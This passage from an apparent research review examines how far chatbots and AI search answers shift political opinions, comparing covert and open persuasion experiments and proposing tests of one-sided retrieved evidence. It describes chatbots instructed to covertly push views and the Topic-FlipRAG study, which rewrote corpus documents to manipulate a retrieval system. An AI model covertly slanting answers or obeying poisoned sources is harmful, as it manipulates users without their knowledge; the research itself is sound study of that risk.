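Part of the tenfold gap may come from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas most covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. This comparison is only suggestive because those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

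Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both argue that AI's ability to persuade people in studies doesn't necessarily translate into real-world influence. The field experiment supports this for covert persuasion, but it doesn't settle what happens when people themselves ask about politics.

### When the user asks the question

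Suppose someone asks an AI search service whether their city should raise the minimum wage, and the answer draws mostly on passages against it. This case differs from the covert condition because the user wants to know about the subject and the whole answer is about it. In the field experiment, people had usually asked about something else, and the sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation.

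A search service's answer also differs from the open conversation, in which the chatbot had information about the person's position, tried to change it and produced a median of 212 words. A search service may give one reply and never receive any sign that the user disagrees. Its answer will often include something from the other side. It may also agree with the user, especially if the question was leading, which would probably strengthen the user's opinion rather than change it.

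A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial shift is about five times the covert effect and half the open one. This result is only a rough guide to AI search, because the subject was different, the participants were paid to raise it and the slant again came from instructions.

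An answer built from retrieved passages may be persuasive because it contains so many facts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely because it supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

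Requiring chatbots to be accurate gives readers some protection from slanted answers, but probably less on policy questions than on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, found that chatbots became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when their instructions allowed only accurate information. Few accurate facts support a false theory, but a chatbot can find plenty for either side of a minimum-wage debate.

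### Changing only the retrieved evidence

Velez and colleagues write that biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they measured, but they didn't test this. Sharma and colleagues changed the sources and the instructions together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The small Topic-FlipRAG study comes closest to isolating the effect of the evidence, because Gong and colleagues changed only documents in the corpus and then compared readers' opinions. But they rewrote those documents to manipulate the system, so the result doesn't show how a one-sided selection of genuine, accurate passages would affect readers.

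None of these experiments varied only the balance of accurate passages and then measured readers' opinions. Researchers could do this by adding one group to Sharma and colleagues' design, with one-sided documents and the neutral prompt. They could also use the quota trial by Yang and colleagues, which already produced answers to the same questions with and without a quota. They would show each version to different readers and ask for their opinions straight away and again a few weeks later.
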